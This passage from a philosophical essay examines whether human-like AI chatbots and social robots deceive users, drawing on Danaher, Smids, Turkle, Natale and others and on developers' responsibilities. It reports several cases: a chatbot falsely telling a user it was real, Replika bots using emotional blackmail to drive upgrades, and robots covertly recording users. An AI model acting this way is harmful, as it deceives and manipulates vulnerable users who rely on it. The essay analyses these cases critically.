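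However, Tarsney's definition gives odd results for some of the people who most need protection. It does not assume that people reason well, and someone with severe dementia might see all the evidence and still believe that a robot cat is alive. Under the definition, a robot that told her it was alive would not be deceiving her, because it would be moving her towards the belief she would endorse after seeing the evidence. Similarly, Blake Lemoine presumably had a good deal of information about LaMDA and time to consider it, and he still concluded that it was sentient. The effect-based definition deals better with the robot cat because it compares people's beliefs with the facts. Tarsney's is more useful when people disagree about what the facts are, as they do about whether machines could be conscious. He offers it as a standard for AI-generated content, not as an account of what "deception"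 ordinarily means, so it does not by itself refute Carson.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The intentional definition works best when somebody designed the misleading signal. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) describes anthropomorphism as a process in which designers put human-like cues into an artefact and the people who interpret it respond by projecting human traits onto it. That description fits Duplex, if engineers added its pauses and hesitations on purpose. It fits a trained language model less well, because such a model learns from text that people wrote, and people often write that they missed each other. The model may therefore produce "I missed you today" although no developer wrote the sentence or asked for it.

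Ordinary fluency may be enough to give users the impression of a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. When text is coherent, responds to what readers have said and is written in the first person, they tend to perceive someone behind it, and knowing that a computer wrote it may not stop them. A developer could remove a synthetic "um" from a telephone voice, but could hardly remove coherence from a chatbot without making it useless.

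Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, writes in *The persona selection model* (2026) that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that this is because a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They add that assistants often appear frustrated when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

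Anthropic has an interest in presenting Claude's human-likeness as something it did not choose. But it also acknowledges that it trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, so some of the human-likeness is a choice. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), a study of chatbots' language, gives some independent support to the claim that the rest was not chosen. It found that models used human-like language pervasively, even alongside disclaimers that they were machines. Technical questions mostly drew replies that set boundaries, while emotional ones drew rich expressions of empathy. The study concludes that the tendency may come from training on human communication and may be hard to change with simple policies.

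The intentional definition of deception requires somebody to design the misleading signal, but nobody designs the sentences a model composes during a conversation. Tarsney gives the example of a political campaign that uses a language model to write individual text messages to voters. Some of the messages might be misleading without anyone on the campaign's staff knowing or wanting it. These messages would not count as deception under the intentional definition, however many voters they misled.

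Under the intentional definition, whether a company deceives its customers also depends on how it produces its sentences. If a company scripts the line "I am a real woman" so that customers will believe it, it deceives them. If it replaces the script with a trained model that often says the same thing, it may no longer be deceiving them, although they are no better off. Defenders of the definition can point to decisions that people did make, such as training the model to be warm, or keeping it on sale after reading transcripts in which users ask whether it is human. This reply is reasonable when one person makes these decisions and knows their consequences.

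Several people, and often several companies, make a human-like agent. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups held in late 2023 with 30 American technology workers. The participants had different ideas of what made a system human-like, including jokes, back-and-forth conversation and ChatGPT's comma errors. One user-experience worker called human-like output an "inherent byproduct" of training on human-written text. An engineer found guidelines hard to write because he or she could not say what it is to be human. Another participant, however, described pressure from superiors to add human-like features, although the company's own research suggested that users did not much want them.

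Knowledge of the risks was also uneven. Of 35 remarks about hazards leading to abuse and fraud, 27 came from policy workers, while engineers mainly treated human-likeness as an aspect of a model's quality. Since engineers design most evaluations of AI systems, a company may never test for the misunderstandings that its other staff expect. Díaz and colleagues add that companies building products on another firm's model often cannot see how that firm developed it. The study is weak evidence about what the leading AI companies know now, because only four participants had worked on training models and the discussions took place three years ago. But it does show how someone who foresees that users will form a false belief may be unable to prevent it.

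The inventor of a machine cannot escape responsibility for its behaviour just because the behaviour was learned. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss a 2007 experiment in which robots evolved the ability to send deceptive signals to other robots. Nobody had programmed the signals, but people had set up the robots' environment and written the objective that guided their evolution. In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) goes further, arguing that some human is always responsible for what a robot does, and that if its actions are unpredictable, people designed it to be that way. He compares social robots to elaborate costumes that a designer wears at a masquerade.

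The costume is a poor comparison for a language model because so many people help make the model. We can know that some human is responsible without knowing which one. With the effect-based definition, we can at least say that users are deceived before we know who is responsible. The definition also avoids an inconsistency in Babel and colleagues, who count human-like design as deception whether it is "intentional or unintentional", once it extends to claims of human-likeness, agency and selfhood, but also define deception as a deliberate act. They would have to drop that definition to keep the first claim.

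### Whether every misunderstanding becomes deception

The main objection to the effect-based definition is that it would count every misunderstanding as deception, and so count even the most careful developers as deceivers. People see happy and sad faces in car headlights, and one product manager in the study by Díaz and colleagues saw personalities in them. Most of these people do not believe that the car is happy, so the definition does not apply to them. But any popular product will have some users who hold false beliefs about it.

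Sharkey and Sharkey can reply that developers are responsible only for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen. The makers of a robot pet may have wanted to amuse and educate children, but they could have predicted that some children would mistake it for a living animal. This reply does not change the definition, so a bizarre misreading would still be a deception, but nobody would be to blame for it. Critics may feel that a deception for which nobody is to blame is just a misunderstanding. The definition could instead include foreseeability, so that a false belief counts as deception only if a competent developer would have expected it. That would exclude the bizarre cases but make deception hard to distinguish from negligence.

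A foreseeability requirement excludes fewer cases than it seems to when a product is very popular, because even rare mistakes become predictable. If one user in ten thousand mistakes a chatbot for a person, and the chatbot has 50 million users, its developer can expect to mislead 5,000 people without knowing who they will be. So it also matters how easily the developer could have prevented the mistake. The developer of a language model has a weak excuse if it only failed to predict a particular sentence, since it is enough to know that the model tends to produce sentences of that kind, and the developer can learn this from a few months of the model's conversations with the public.

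Another reply is that only harmful deceptions are wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey worry about people who think a robot cares for them and people who overestimate what it understands. An adult might leave a child with a robot that cannot tell whether the child is picking up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into a toaster. Here the danger comes directly from the adult's false belief. Their evidence on emotional harm is less convincing. They cite neglected children in Romanian orphanages and Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers, though they acknowledge this evidence is indirect. Those infants suffered because they lacked care, and a baby left with a robot would lack it too, whatever the baby believed.

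Some people who work in dementia care also judge robots mainly by their effects. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals and managers put more weight on residents' wellbeing than on deception, and saw a realistic appearance as an advantage. But a doctor interviewed for *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* was troubled by the deception itself, and felt that using robots meant somehow deceiving people. Considering harm helps developers decide which false beliefs to worry about most, but it doesn't show whether this doctor's patients are deceived.

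The objection is weaker still if the definition covers only misreadings that are reasonable in the circumstances. Sætra also judges deception by its effect on the target, but he takes into account what people in that situation can expect. A theatre audience has no complaint against an actor for pretending to be a king, and in some markets buyers know that the seller's first price is far too high. Babel and colleagues find no anthropomorphic deception in a robot vacuum cleaner that is not presented as human-like, even if its owner names it.

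A standard based on what a reasonable adult would believe would leave out young children and many people with dementia, whose false beliefs prompted much of this debate. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* cites research suggesting that changing a robot's shape would be too simple a way to prevent such beliefs in dementia care, because people read human-like intent into many kinds of technology. A fairer standard would be based on what the people a product is meant for or known to reach are likely to believe. Under that standard, a toy manufacturer would not be deceiving a care home resident who finds a grandchild's doll and takes it for a baby, but a company that sold the same doll to care homes as therapy would have to expect that residents might make this mistake.

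## The view that human-like behaviour is usually not deceptive

Defenders of the intentional and effect-based definitions disagree about what a developer has to intend, but most of them assume that a user who thinks a robot cares about her is mistaken. Some philosophers doubt that she is mistaken, and others doubt that people who respond warmly to machines hold any such belief. If either group is right, a companion program that says it is glad to see someone often deceives nobody, whatever its developer intended.

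### Danaher's definition

Danaher makes the most detailed case. He thinks the usual definitions of deception are confusing for robots, because one thing robots may mislead people about is whether they have beliefs and intentions at all. On his own definition, robotic deception occurs when:

1. a robot uses a signal, such as a statement or a human-like cue;
2. it does so in a way that violates the norms or expectations people usually attach to that signal, most often because the signal is false or misleading; and
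3. this serves an ulterior end, which may belong to the robot or to a third party such as its manufacturer.

Danaher adapted this from the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who wrote about the norms of conversation. If a friend asks what you thought of his poem and you reply that he must have put a lot of work into it, you dodge the question, but politeness allows this. A true statement can still violate a norm if its purpose is to distract, which Isaac and Bridewell call paltering. Mary's truthful remark about Valentino's mononucleosis is an example. Danaher extends the idea from statements to faces, voices and gestures.

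This definition leads to different conclusions from the other two. People expect a caller who hesitates to be searching for words. When Google's Duplex called a hair salon, it hesitated without searching for words, and the hesitations helped it get the booking. The call therefore seems to meet all three conditions, even if the engineers only wanted the conversation to run smoothly. But someone who hears anger in a robot vacuum cleaner's bumping has not been deceived, because the bumping isn't a signal and serves no further purpose.

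Almost every feature of a commercial product serves some company purpose, so the third condition rules out few of them. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second condition, and whether a robot violates a norm when it displays affection.

### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher argues that human-like behaviour in robots is usually not deceptive. His argument depends on what he calls ethical behaviourism, the theory that we should decide how to regard a robot ethically from its outward behaviour alone.

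Danaher first argues that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of someone else's inner states. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has to go by what he says and does. If he said he loved her but did not act like it, she would have good reason to doubt him.

Danaher then denies that other evidence could outweigh the evidence of behaviour. He sees no justification for saying that a whimpering dog expresses pain and a whimpering robot does not, just because the dog consists of living tissue. He also objects to requiring a brain, because some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue and still behave much like other adults, and nobody concludes that their feelings are fake. He thinks we would find it hard to dismiss what such a person said and did even if they turned out to have no brain tissue at all, though he accepts that this may be impossible.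 Since we are unsure which physical features matter, he would rather include too many beings in our moral concern than too few.

If a robot behaves in every way as if it cares for someone, that person therefore has good reason to believe it does. A display of affection does not violate the norms for such displays merely because a robot produces it. Most of what critics call superficial state deception, in which an agent signals an inner state it lacks, would then not be deception.

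The theory is about what counts as evidence of feelings, not what feelings are, and it allows for mistakes. For example, a robot with painted eyes cannot see, and a user can discover this by asking it what she is wearing or checking whether its gaze follows her around the room. Danaher requires the behaviour to be consistent and complete. A robot that is affectionate on some days and acts against its owner's interests on others may be a false friend. If a robot shows affection but does few of the other things friends do, he would call its affection limited rather than false.

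Big sis Billie would fail this test because it has no face and so cannot blush, and about a thousand words of flirtation are far from a complete display of love. Danaher's theory is therefore a weaker defence of existing companion chatbots than it first seems. It also relies on users to check a machine's behaviour thoroughly, which lonely or confused people may be unable to do. Danaher acknowledges that people jump to conclusions about robots and that somebody could exploit this.

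### When developers train a machine to seem caring

A person who sits up with a sick friend presumably does so because she cares, but if a robot does the same, we know that engineers built it to. Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, argues that this knowledge is evidence, along with the robot's behaviour, and that Danaher has no good reason to exclude it. Smids was responding to the fuller version of Danaher's theory in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, which concerns whether robots can have moral status. But the objection applies equally to deception, because Danaher treats behaviour as decisive in both cases.

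Smids points out that we infer feelings because they are the best explanation of behaviour. When someone hits a dog and it screams, shrinks away and later avoids that person, the best explanation is that it feels pain. The dog also has a nervous system and shares an evolutionary history with us. A robot dog might behave the same way, but Smids finds it far more plausible that its engineers designed it to simulate pain. Nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and real pain would add nothing to what customers see.

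Danaher had answered a similar objection by arguing that manufactured things can have moral status. Smids does not deny this. He claims only that a robot's behaviour is weak evidence of feeling when we know of another good explanation for it.

Probabilities make the objection clearer. How strongly a display supports the belief that an agent cares depends on the ratio

P(display | the agent cares) / P(display | the agent does not care).

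Suppose that 60% of people who care about a friend would sit up with him through an illness, but only 3% of people who don't care would. Sitting up is then strong evidence of caring, because people who care are 20 times as likely to do it. Now suppose that a companion program greets returning users with "I missed you" 95% of the time, whether or not it can miss anyone. The greeting is then no evidence that the program can miss anyone, because it is equally likely either way.

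Smids had in mind robots whose engineers planned the displays. Nobody plans a language model's individual sentences, but its training on human text, and any reward its developers gave it for warm replies, would explain its affectionate behaviour just as well. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) similarly accepts that designers can build human-like features into a robot without consciously meaning to. Consistency and completeness don't help much either, because training on enough human text could produce the whole range of affectionate behaviour at once.

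In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), Schwitzgebel and Pober defend a more general version of the objection. They think that if we met aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume the aliens were conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be conscious when similar beings were not. But they think this assumption doesn't hold for things people designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Schwitzgebel's blog post *New in Draft* (2024) gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples. Danaher had listed an earlier paper co-written by Schwitzgebel among those that take a robot's outward signals seriously, at least under certain conditions.

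*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) replies on Danaher's side that if we could tell a machine from a human only by opening it up, it would be absurd to require this before crediting it with a mind, because we don't perform "cognitive biopsies" on people. This is a fair point about a machine of unknown origin, but we don't need to open up a commercial chatbot, since everybody can know that a company trained it on human writing.

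Danaher could also tell users to look for behaviour that training for warmth would not produce, such as a program urging a lonely user to log off and ring her sister. Such behaviour would be better evidence until developers began training for it too.

These objections show that a user has little reason to believe a chatbot that says it missed her. They do not show that machines lack feelings, and Smids does not claim otherwise. The objections are still a problem for Danaher, because his own definition of deception follows Isaac and Bridewell in including "bullshitting", or speaking with reckless disregard for the truth. People who say "I missed you" normally know whether they did. A developer that trains a program to say it, without caring whether it is true, seems to violate the norm for that sentence even if it happens to be true.

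### Emotional cues without false beliefs

Damiano and Dumouchel (2018) argue in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* that emotional cues can work on people who have no beliefs about a machine's inner life. They reach a conclusion similar to Danaher's without claiming that users have good reason to think robots care.

In Damiano and Dumouchel's main example, a friend lends you his jigsaw and tells you, "Be careful, it is a bit temperamental!" He is warning you to handle it gently and leaving you to work out how, not claiming that it has moods. Damiano and Dumouchel think people talk like this when a thing stops behaving like a dependable tool and they have to adjust to it, as they would to another person. Such adjustment does not require beliefs about minds, since even very young infants coordinate their actions with other people's.

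Some social robots exploit this ability through what engineers call an affective loop. The robot's expression prompts an emotional response in the user, the robot responds to that, and the user gradually becomes more involved. On this account, the robot's smile is not a report of an inner feeling, so it cannot be a false report. Damiano and Dumouchel add that much human emotion works the same way, with each person's expressions directly shaping what the other feels and is ready to do.

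Some evidence supports this view. According to *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, the same person may treat a thing as human-like at one moment and realistically at the next, so how they treat it does not depend on what they know about it. For example, the person with dementia who told Paro "I love you" also remarked on its batteries. Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, cites research in which users of the companion program Replika became strongly attached to it while well aware that it was software.

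But this evidence shows only that emotional cues can work without false beliefs, not that users have none. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that treating a thing as an agent often leads people to form beliefs about its mental states, which may be false. The jigsaw is also an easy case for this view, because the owner is speaking loosely and both friends know it. A chatbot that writes "I missed you" is making a claim about itself, which the jigsaw does not do, and no friend is there to show that the claim is a figure of speech.

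### Turkle's objection

Sherry Turkle, who has studied how children and older people behave with robots, thinks that social robots create a harmful illusion. As Damiano and Dumouchel report her argument, the robots press our "Darwinian buttons" by setting off responses that belong to strong emotional bonds, such as a child's urge to nurture. Users often describe the result as mutual love and care, which the robot cannot give. Turkle grants that simulated thinking may be thinking, but holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". She concludes that we should keep such machines out of human relationships altogether.

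Damiano and Dumouchel ask why feeling should differ from thinking in this way. They trace the difference to Descartes, who treated an emotion as a private event that may or may not match its outward expression. They argue that if emotions are partly a way of coordinating with others, the contrast between genuine and simulated emotion is much less clear. Danaher agrees with them against Turkle but is more cautious about their theory. He thinks they come close to treating an emotion as genuine whenever it is useful to the relationship, whereas he believes people can be right or wrong about what a robot feels.

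Turkle's distinction does not really depend on Descartes's views. If a machine simulates a calculation and gets the right answer, we have everything we wanted from it. But someone who wants to be loved wants to matter to somebody, and a machine that feels nothing cannot provide this, even if it smiles at all the right moments.

But this only makes a robot's love a poor substitute, and a person can knowingly accept one. The charge of deception also requires users to believe that the robot loves them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Turkle's subjects often spoke of mutual affection, but Smids, citing research by Turkle and colleagues, writes that most people know, when asked directly, that robots such as Paro lack the emotions people project onto them. For these people, the worry should be that robots will displace human company, and telling them the truth about robots would do little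 to prevent that.

Damiano and Dumouchel also object that Turkle's position condemns all social robots for the same reason. They compare a robot that helps autistic children develop social skills with a sex robot that lets its owner act out a rape. If the fault in both is fakery, the sex robot's owner can reply that a fake rape hurts nobody. Most people would think this reply misses what is wrong with the sex robot. The example shows that human-like machines raise ethical questions besides deception, but not that deception is unimportant.

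### Designers and users as stage magicians

Turkle begins her book *Alone Together* with a line from Plato: "Everything that deceives may be said to enchant." In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) considers whether people can enjoy an enchantment without anyone deceiving them, as they seem to at a magic show.

The comparison with magic came from Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked for Apple. In 1993 he described a magic act as having two realities: the magician's, which consists of sleight of hand and trick equipment, and the spectators', in which impossible things happen. The act is honest as long as the magician does not claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. In the same way, designers may give a computer a warm and intelligent character, provided that users can learn that the computer itself is neither. Designers must therefore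 both create the illusion and reveal it. Coeckelbergh finds this view attractive but remarks that, while researchers may happily show their tricks in the laboratory, companies often hide them in the robots they sell.

Coeckelbergh nevertheless thinks that Tognazzini treats the audience as too passive and separates reality from illusion too sharply. Someone who crosses a street to catch an imaginary creature in the game Pokémon Go has a single experience, not a real one and a fake one. A person with a companion robot helps to create the companionship, so designer, user and machine perform it together. He would therefore ask whether a performance is good for the people in it, rather than whether the robot's emotions are real. For instance, he would ask whether young children should take part in a performance of friendship with a machine.

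Designers still bear considerable responsibility on this view. They must answer for the kinds of performance their products make possible and for the consequences in people's lives, including some unintended ones. Coeckelbergh suggests that they work through worst-case scenarios in advance. Users share the responsibility because they help to create the performance. Machines are not responsible, because they can react when someone holds them to account but cannot really respond.

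The comparison with a magic show works best for people who know that they are watching a show. Coeckelbergh writes that we generally know and accept this, but the employee at the hair salon had not knowingly agreed to a performance. Thongbue Wongbandue repeatedly asked Billie whether it was real, much as someone might ask a magician after the show whether he really has powers. Tognazzini's honest magician would say no. Coeckelbergh could condemn Billie's answer because of the harm that followed. But the answer would have wronged Wongbandue even if he had missed his train and gone safely home, because he had asked a sincere question and received a false reply. This wrong is hard to explain without the idea of deception.

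### Banal deception

Natale also emphasises that users take part in illusions, but he keeps the word "deception" and applies it more widely than the critics do. His term "banal deception" covers illusions so basic to how a medium works that people hardly notice them. Cinema, for example, makes people see movement in a series of still pictures. Voice assistants have human-like voices but no visible body, so users can imagine a personality for them, and different users imagine different ones.

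These illusions are often useful. Alexa fits into a household more easily when people talk to it as if it were a person. When the researcher Andrea Guzman interviewed users of Siri, they wanted to know whether Siri was making them lazy and whether it was rude to talk to a phone around other people, not where the line between humans and machines lies.

Natale finds banal deception in chatbots too. He cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who thought ChatGPT succeeded partly because its replies appear word by word, as if someone were spelling them out. This encourages people to imagine a writer. Language models do produce text piece by piece, so the effect is not pure pretence, but the developers could have shown each reply only once it was finished.

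Natale places these cases on a spectrum, with fraud and outright lies at the other end. He thinks whether a case is acceptable depends on its outcome, not on whether it counts as deception. A companion chatbot that makes users feel empathy seems harmless, but would seem less so if its maker used that empathy to influence how people vote. Even mild illusions can do damage. For example, giving assistants female voices may reinforce the stereotype that women belong in subordinate roles.

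He anticipates the objection that this makes deception the same as ordinary perception, and replies that mild and serious cases have enough in common to study together. That is reasonable for a historian of media. It is less helpful for deciding whether a developer has wronged anyone, because cinema-goers see movement without believing anything false about the film, whereas a chatbot user may falsely believe that somebody is fond of her.

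Natale writes that users willingly join in the deception and also that they are usually unaware of it. He allows that people may play along deliberately at some times and unconsciously at others. But a developer can cite a user's willing participation only for the times when the user knew what she was joining in.

Umbrello and Natale (2024), in *Reframing Deception for Human-Centered AI*, use the distinction between banal and strong deception to advise designers of conversational AI to use banal deception for social good while avoiding its risks. This at least gives designers a reason to examine a voice or a name that nobody chose with bad intentions. However, the same design can be banal for one user and not for another. For example, "I'm here for you" is a pleasantry to someone who wants a recipe, but it may mean much more to someone whose husband has just died.

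Recent work on generative AI has broadened the idea further. Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12. They counted false, inaccurate or misleading output as banal deception, and participants most often reported over-simplified and outdated information. These are real problems, but outdated information has little to do with human-like cues, and by the same standard an old encyclopaedia would also be deceptive.

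Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, stay closer to Natale's idea. They argue that a chatbot's ease of use hides the deception, since the friendly conversation that helps users also leads them to forget they are using a machine. Their main example is a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The parents allege that ChatGPT gradually became his main source of companionship, reinforced his dependence on it and discouraged him from seeking help from his family or professionals. For Narwane and colleagues, the deception is that the user comes to treat the chatbot as an emotional partner. This account has the same weakness as the words "or behave as if" in Grodzinsky and colleagues' formula, because someone can depend on a program while knowing exactly what it is. The harm the parents allege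 would be just as serious if their son had no false beliefs about ChatGPT.

Narwane and colleagues describe such deception as "co-produced" by the model's training and the user's own projections. They recognise that calling users complicit may sound harsh, and that children are less able to stay in control. They hope that users who see their own part in the illusion can withdraw from it, with help from education and software tools. They also recommend that auditors follow conversations over time, because a single screenshot would not reveal growing dependence. Even so, developers have more control than users because they can change the program for everyone, not just their own habits.

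### What the defenders still condemn

None of these positions excuses everything that critics object to. Coeckelbergh sees a problem when someone claims that a machine has emotions but its performance does not support the claim. Danaher's main concern is hidden state deception, such as secret recording, which he compares to betrayal by a friend. He thinks that critics who group it with a robot's smile make it seem less serious than it is.

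Sharkey and Sharkey still disagree with Danaher about a woman whose companion program has been affectionate every day for two years, has concealed nothing, and has convinced her that it loves her. They would say that she is deceived, while Danaher would say that she has good reason for her belief if the program's behaviour has been as complete and consistent as a loving person's. Given what we know about how developers train such programs, her evidence is much weaker than it looks, which supports Sharkey and Sharkey's view to that extent.

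Few commercial programs will conceal as little as this one. Danaher allows that an expression of affection can be genuine by his standard and still conceal something else. If a company trains its program to be affectionate because affection keeps customers subscribing, the affection helps to hide the program's second function, which is to hold their attention. Danaher could then accept that the program loves the woman and still conclude that it deceives her.

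## Whether developers are held to a higher ethical standard

Most people would forgive a man for not mentioning that he is being warmer than usual to a friend because he hopes to borrow money. Many would judge a company more harshly for not mentioning that it uses a companion program's affection to keep customers subscribing. Philosophers disagree about whether this harsher judgment is justified.

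Developers might be held to a higher standard than the machines they build, other manufacturers, or ordinary people who deceive one another. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, if a chatbot cannot understand what it has done wrong, that is a reason to blame its developer instead of the chatbot, but not to blame the developer more than a human liar. A higher standard might forbid things that other people may do, such as telling white lies, or require things they need not do, such as finding out what their listeners believe.

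### Answering for what a machine says

Developers are easiest to compare with machines. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot cannot be responsible for deception, because even an autonomous robot can only do what people have programmed or trained it to do. They criticise roboticists who describe their robots as deceivers. In 2012 Ronald Arkin and colleagues reported that robots had deceived an observer about which route they had taken, but a programmer had hand-coded the deceptive behaviour.

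Machines that change their own behaviour are a harder case. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had set out conditions under which an artificial agent would count as a moral agent. In reply, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf imagined an agent whose behaviour depends on a table, in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (2008). They argue that if the agent cannot modify the table, it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They argue that the designer still has "strong moral responsibility" if the agent can modify the whole table, and can learn and have intentions in the sense that applies to machines.

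Current chatbots fall between these cases. Training, rather than a designer, sets the parameters that determine what a language model writes, but the model usually cannot change them while it talks to a customer. If designers remain responsible even for agents that rewrite themselves, they can hardly avoid responsibility for these chatbots.

Grodzinsky and colleagues' 2015 paper on deception ends by discussing the role and responsibility of developers when humans and artificial agents have to trust one another. *Behind the Mask* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2015) calls for careful consideration before anyone develops robots that can masquerade as human.

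Developers are not the only people held responsible. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral responsibility for computing artifacts*, discuss The Rules, a set of principles begun in March 2010 that more than 50 people from nine countries had signed. The Rules give responsibilities to users as well as computing professionals. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* adds managers, financiers, journalists and policymakers, because they too influence how people develop and understand these agents. But a developer does not become less responsible merely because an investor or a user is responsible too.

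Sætra borrows from Thomas Hobbes the distinction between an actor, who performs an action, and its author, who is responsible for it. In his view, a robot can be an actor, but a human is always the author, such as the producer, the distributor or the owner who uses it. He therefore describes robot deception as "human deception by way of robots".

This prevents a company from using its machine as an excuse, but it supports an equal standard, not a higher one. If Meta deceived Thongbue Wongbandue through its chatbot Big sis Billie, it did what a human con artist does. Anyone who thinks Meta should face stricter rules than the con artist has to identify a difference between their positions.

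### Knowledge, scale and the ability to check

People tolerate a good deal of mild deception from one another. A lawyer says she is confident that the jury will find her client innocent, and a teacher assures a struggling pupil that he can master the material, though neither may feel confident. Tarsney, who argues for stricter standards for AI than for humans, thinks such deception does little damage for two reasons. People expect these remarks and discount them, using an understanding of human psychology that comes from instinct, introspection and thousands of years of shared experience. They are also roughly equal in intelligence and eloquence, so nobody can take much advantage of anyone else by subtle means.

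Neither fact holds for AI systems. Users have no comparable experience of language models, so they do not know how much to discount a chatbot's "I'm confident". Tarsney also expects AI systems to become very effective at misleading people without breaching ordinary human standards of honesty. People may also rely on these systems without thinking. Tarsney admits that he trusts navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. His standard applies to what AI systems say, but in practice the developer would have to meet it.

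Developers also know more than users do. A user sees only her own conversations, while the company can study millions of them and compare different versions of the program. Only the company can find out whether "I missed you" persuades some users that the program has feelings. This argument for a higher standard is weaker for a small firm that builds its product on another company's model and cannot see how that company trained it.

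The number of users matters because a developer makes one choice for all of them. Let *n* be the number of users, *p* the probability that a design misleads any one of them in a harmful way, and *h* the average cost of the harm. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent the harm is worth taking if

*n* × *p* × *h* > *C*.

Suppose a precaution costs £100,000, and without it a design would harm one user in 10,000, with an average harm equivalent to losing £100. For one person talking to one friend, the expected harm is a penny, so the precaution would be absurd. A company with 50 million users would be careless to omit it, because the expected harm is £500,000.

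This calculation applies the same rule to the friend and to the company. The company has to do more because of its circumstances, and a newspaper columnist whose health advice reached 50 million readers would have to take similar care. Mistakes in a newspaper column are easier to correct, though, because anyone can read it and complain, whereas a chatbot may tell each user something different in private. Scale multiplies benefits as well as harms, so it is a reason to use a warm voice carefully rather than avoid one.

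Evans and colleagues, cited by Tarsney, argue that stricter rules would also be easier to enforce for AI than for humans. Companies can monitor a system's statements and automate much of the checking, whereas policing everybody's white lies would be intolerable. People may also think it less important to protect a machine's right to lie than a human's. One of the main reasons for being lenient with humans therefore does not apply to AI, though this does not show that stricter rules are justified.

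### What professional codes require

Doctors and lawyers face stricter rules than other people partly because their clients cannot check their work. Computing professionals have also adopted rules, the best known of which are in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (2018). Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on deception, sat on the executive committee of the code's task force.

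Principle 1.3 of the ACM code counts "deliberately false or misleading claims" as violations. It also requires computing professionals to fully disclose a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". Nobody expects this kind of disclosure from an ordinary person who tells a friend that she missed him.

The principle leaves some gaps, however. A developer who tells the managers of a care home exactly what a robot can do may have informed the appropriate parties, even if the residents do not know. The word "deliberately" seems to exclude a voice that misleads users without anyone intending it to. The code is also for computing professionals, but someone in marketing may write the claim that a toy has real emotions.

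The fifth of The Rules is broader. It applies to anyone who designs, develops, deploys, promotes or evaluates a computing artefact, including marketers. Under this rule, they should not deceive users "explicitly or implicitly" about the artefact, its foreseeable effects, or the system of people and technology around it. The developer of a companion program designed to hold customers' attention would probably break the rule by hiding that purpose, even if everything the program said about itself were true.

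The fourth British principle of robotics, which Collins criticised for its undefined terms, goes beyond the ordinary standard by requiring developers to make a robot's machine nature transparent. Most people would already condemn anyone who exploited vulnerable users by deceiving them, but under this requirement developers must also prevent misunderstandings that they did not deliberately cause. Under the ordinary standard, a hospital visitor should correct a patient who mistakes him for a doctor and starts describing symptoms, but he does not have to wear a badge saying that he is not a doctor.

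Professional codes are good evidence of what a profession expects of its members, but weaker evidence of what those members owe other people, because a profession can expect too little.

### Loyalty and betrayal

The man who hopes for a loan would deserve much more criticism if he had spent two years passing his friend's secrets to a salesman. Danaher thinks some companies do something similar through the robots they sell and should therefore face stricter rules. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. Buying something in a shop is a thin relation, in which a contract limits what each side owes the other. Thick relations, such as those with family and friends, have no fixed term or single purpose. They are held together by things like shared memories and a sense of belonging, which Margalit compares to glue. People in thick relations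 have to protect one another's interests, and betrayal "unglues" the relation by giving the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what it meant. Betrayal typically involves a third party, as in an affair.

Companies market some robots as companions, friends or carers. Danaher argues that these companies should not escape the duties of loyalty that go with such roles merely because the friend is a machine. If a companion robot looks away as if to give the user privacy, while recording them for an advertiser, this is a betrayal as well as a deception. A robot that serves coffee and secretly records its customers also deceives them, but they have little relationship with it. A company would therefore find it harder to justify concealment by appealing to some wider benefit when the robot is a companion than when it serves coffee.

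Danaher argues that a robot owes its loyalty to its user rather than to the company that built it, because the user shares experiences and affection with the robot, while the manufacturer is an outsider to their relationship. His question of whose motives a robot's signals really serve is therefore a test of loyalty. Sætra similarly calls social robots sycophantic, meaning that designers make them please people to achieve the designers' own goals. Babel and colleagues cite research that recorded Replika's chatbots using emotional blackmail to press users to continue conversations and pay for upgrades. These messages used the language of friendship for the company's benefit, and they would be disloyal even if Replika had been open about its business model.

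Danaher's argument depends on his view that a robot's affection can be genuine. He notes the irony that robots can betray us only if their displays of friendship are not already deceptive. Margalit suggests that thick relations are uniquely human. Anyone who agrees with Smids that a robot's behaviour is weak evidence of feeling will doubt that there is a real friendship to betray.

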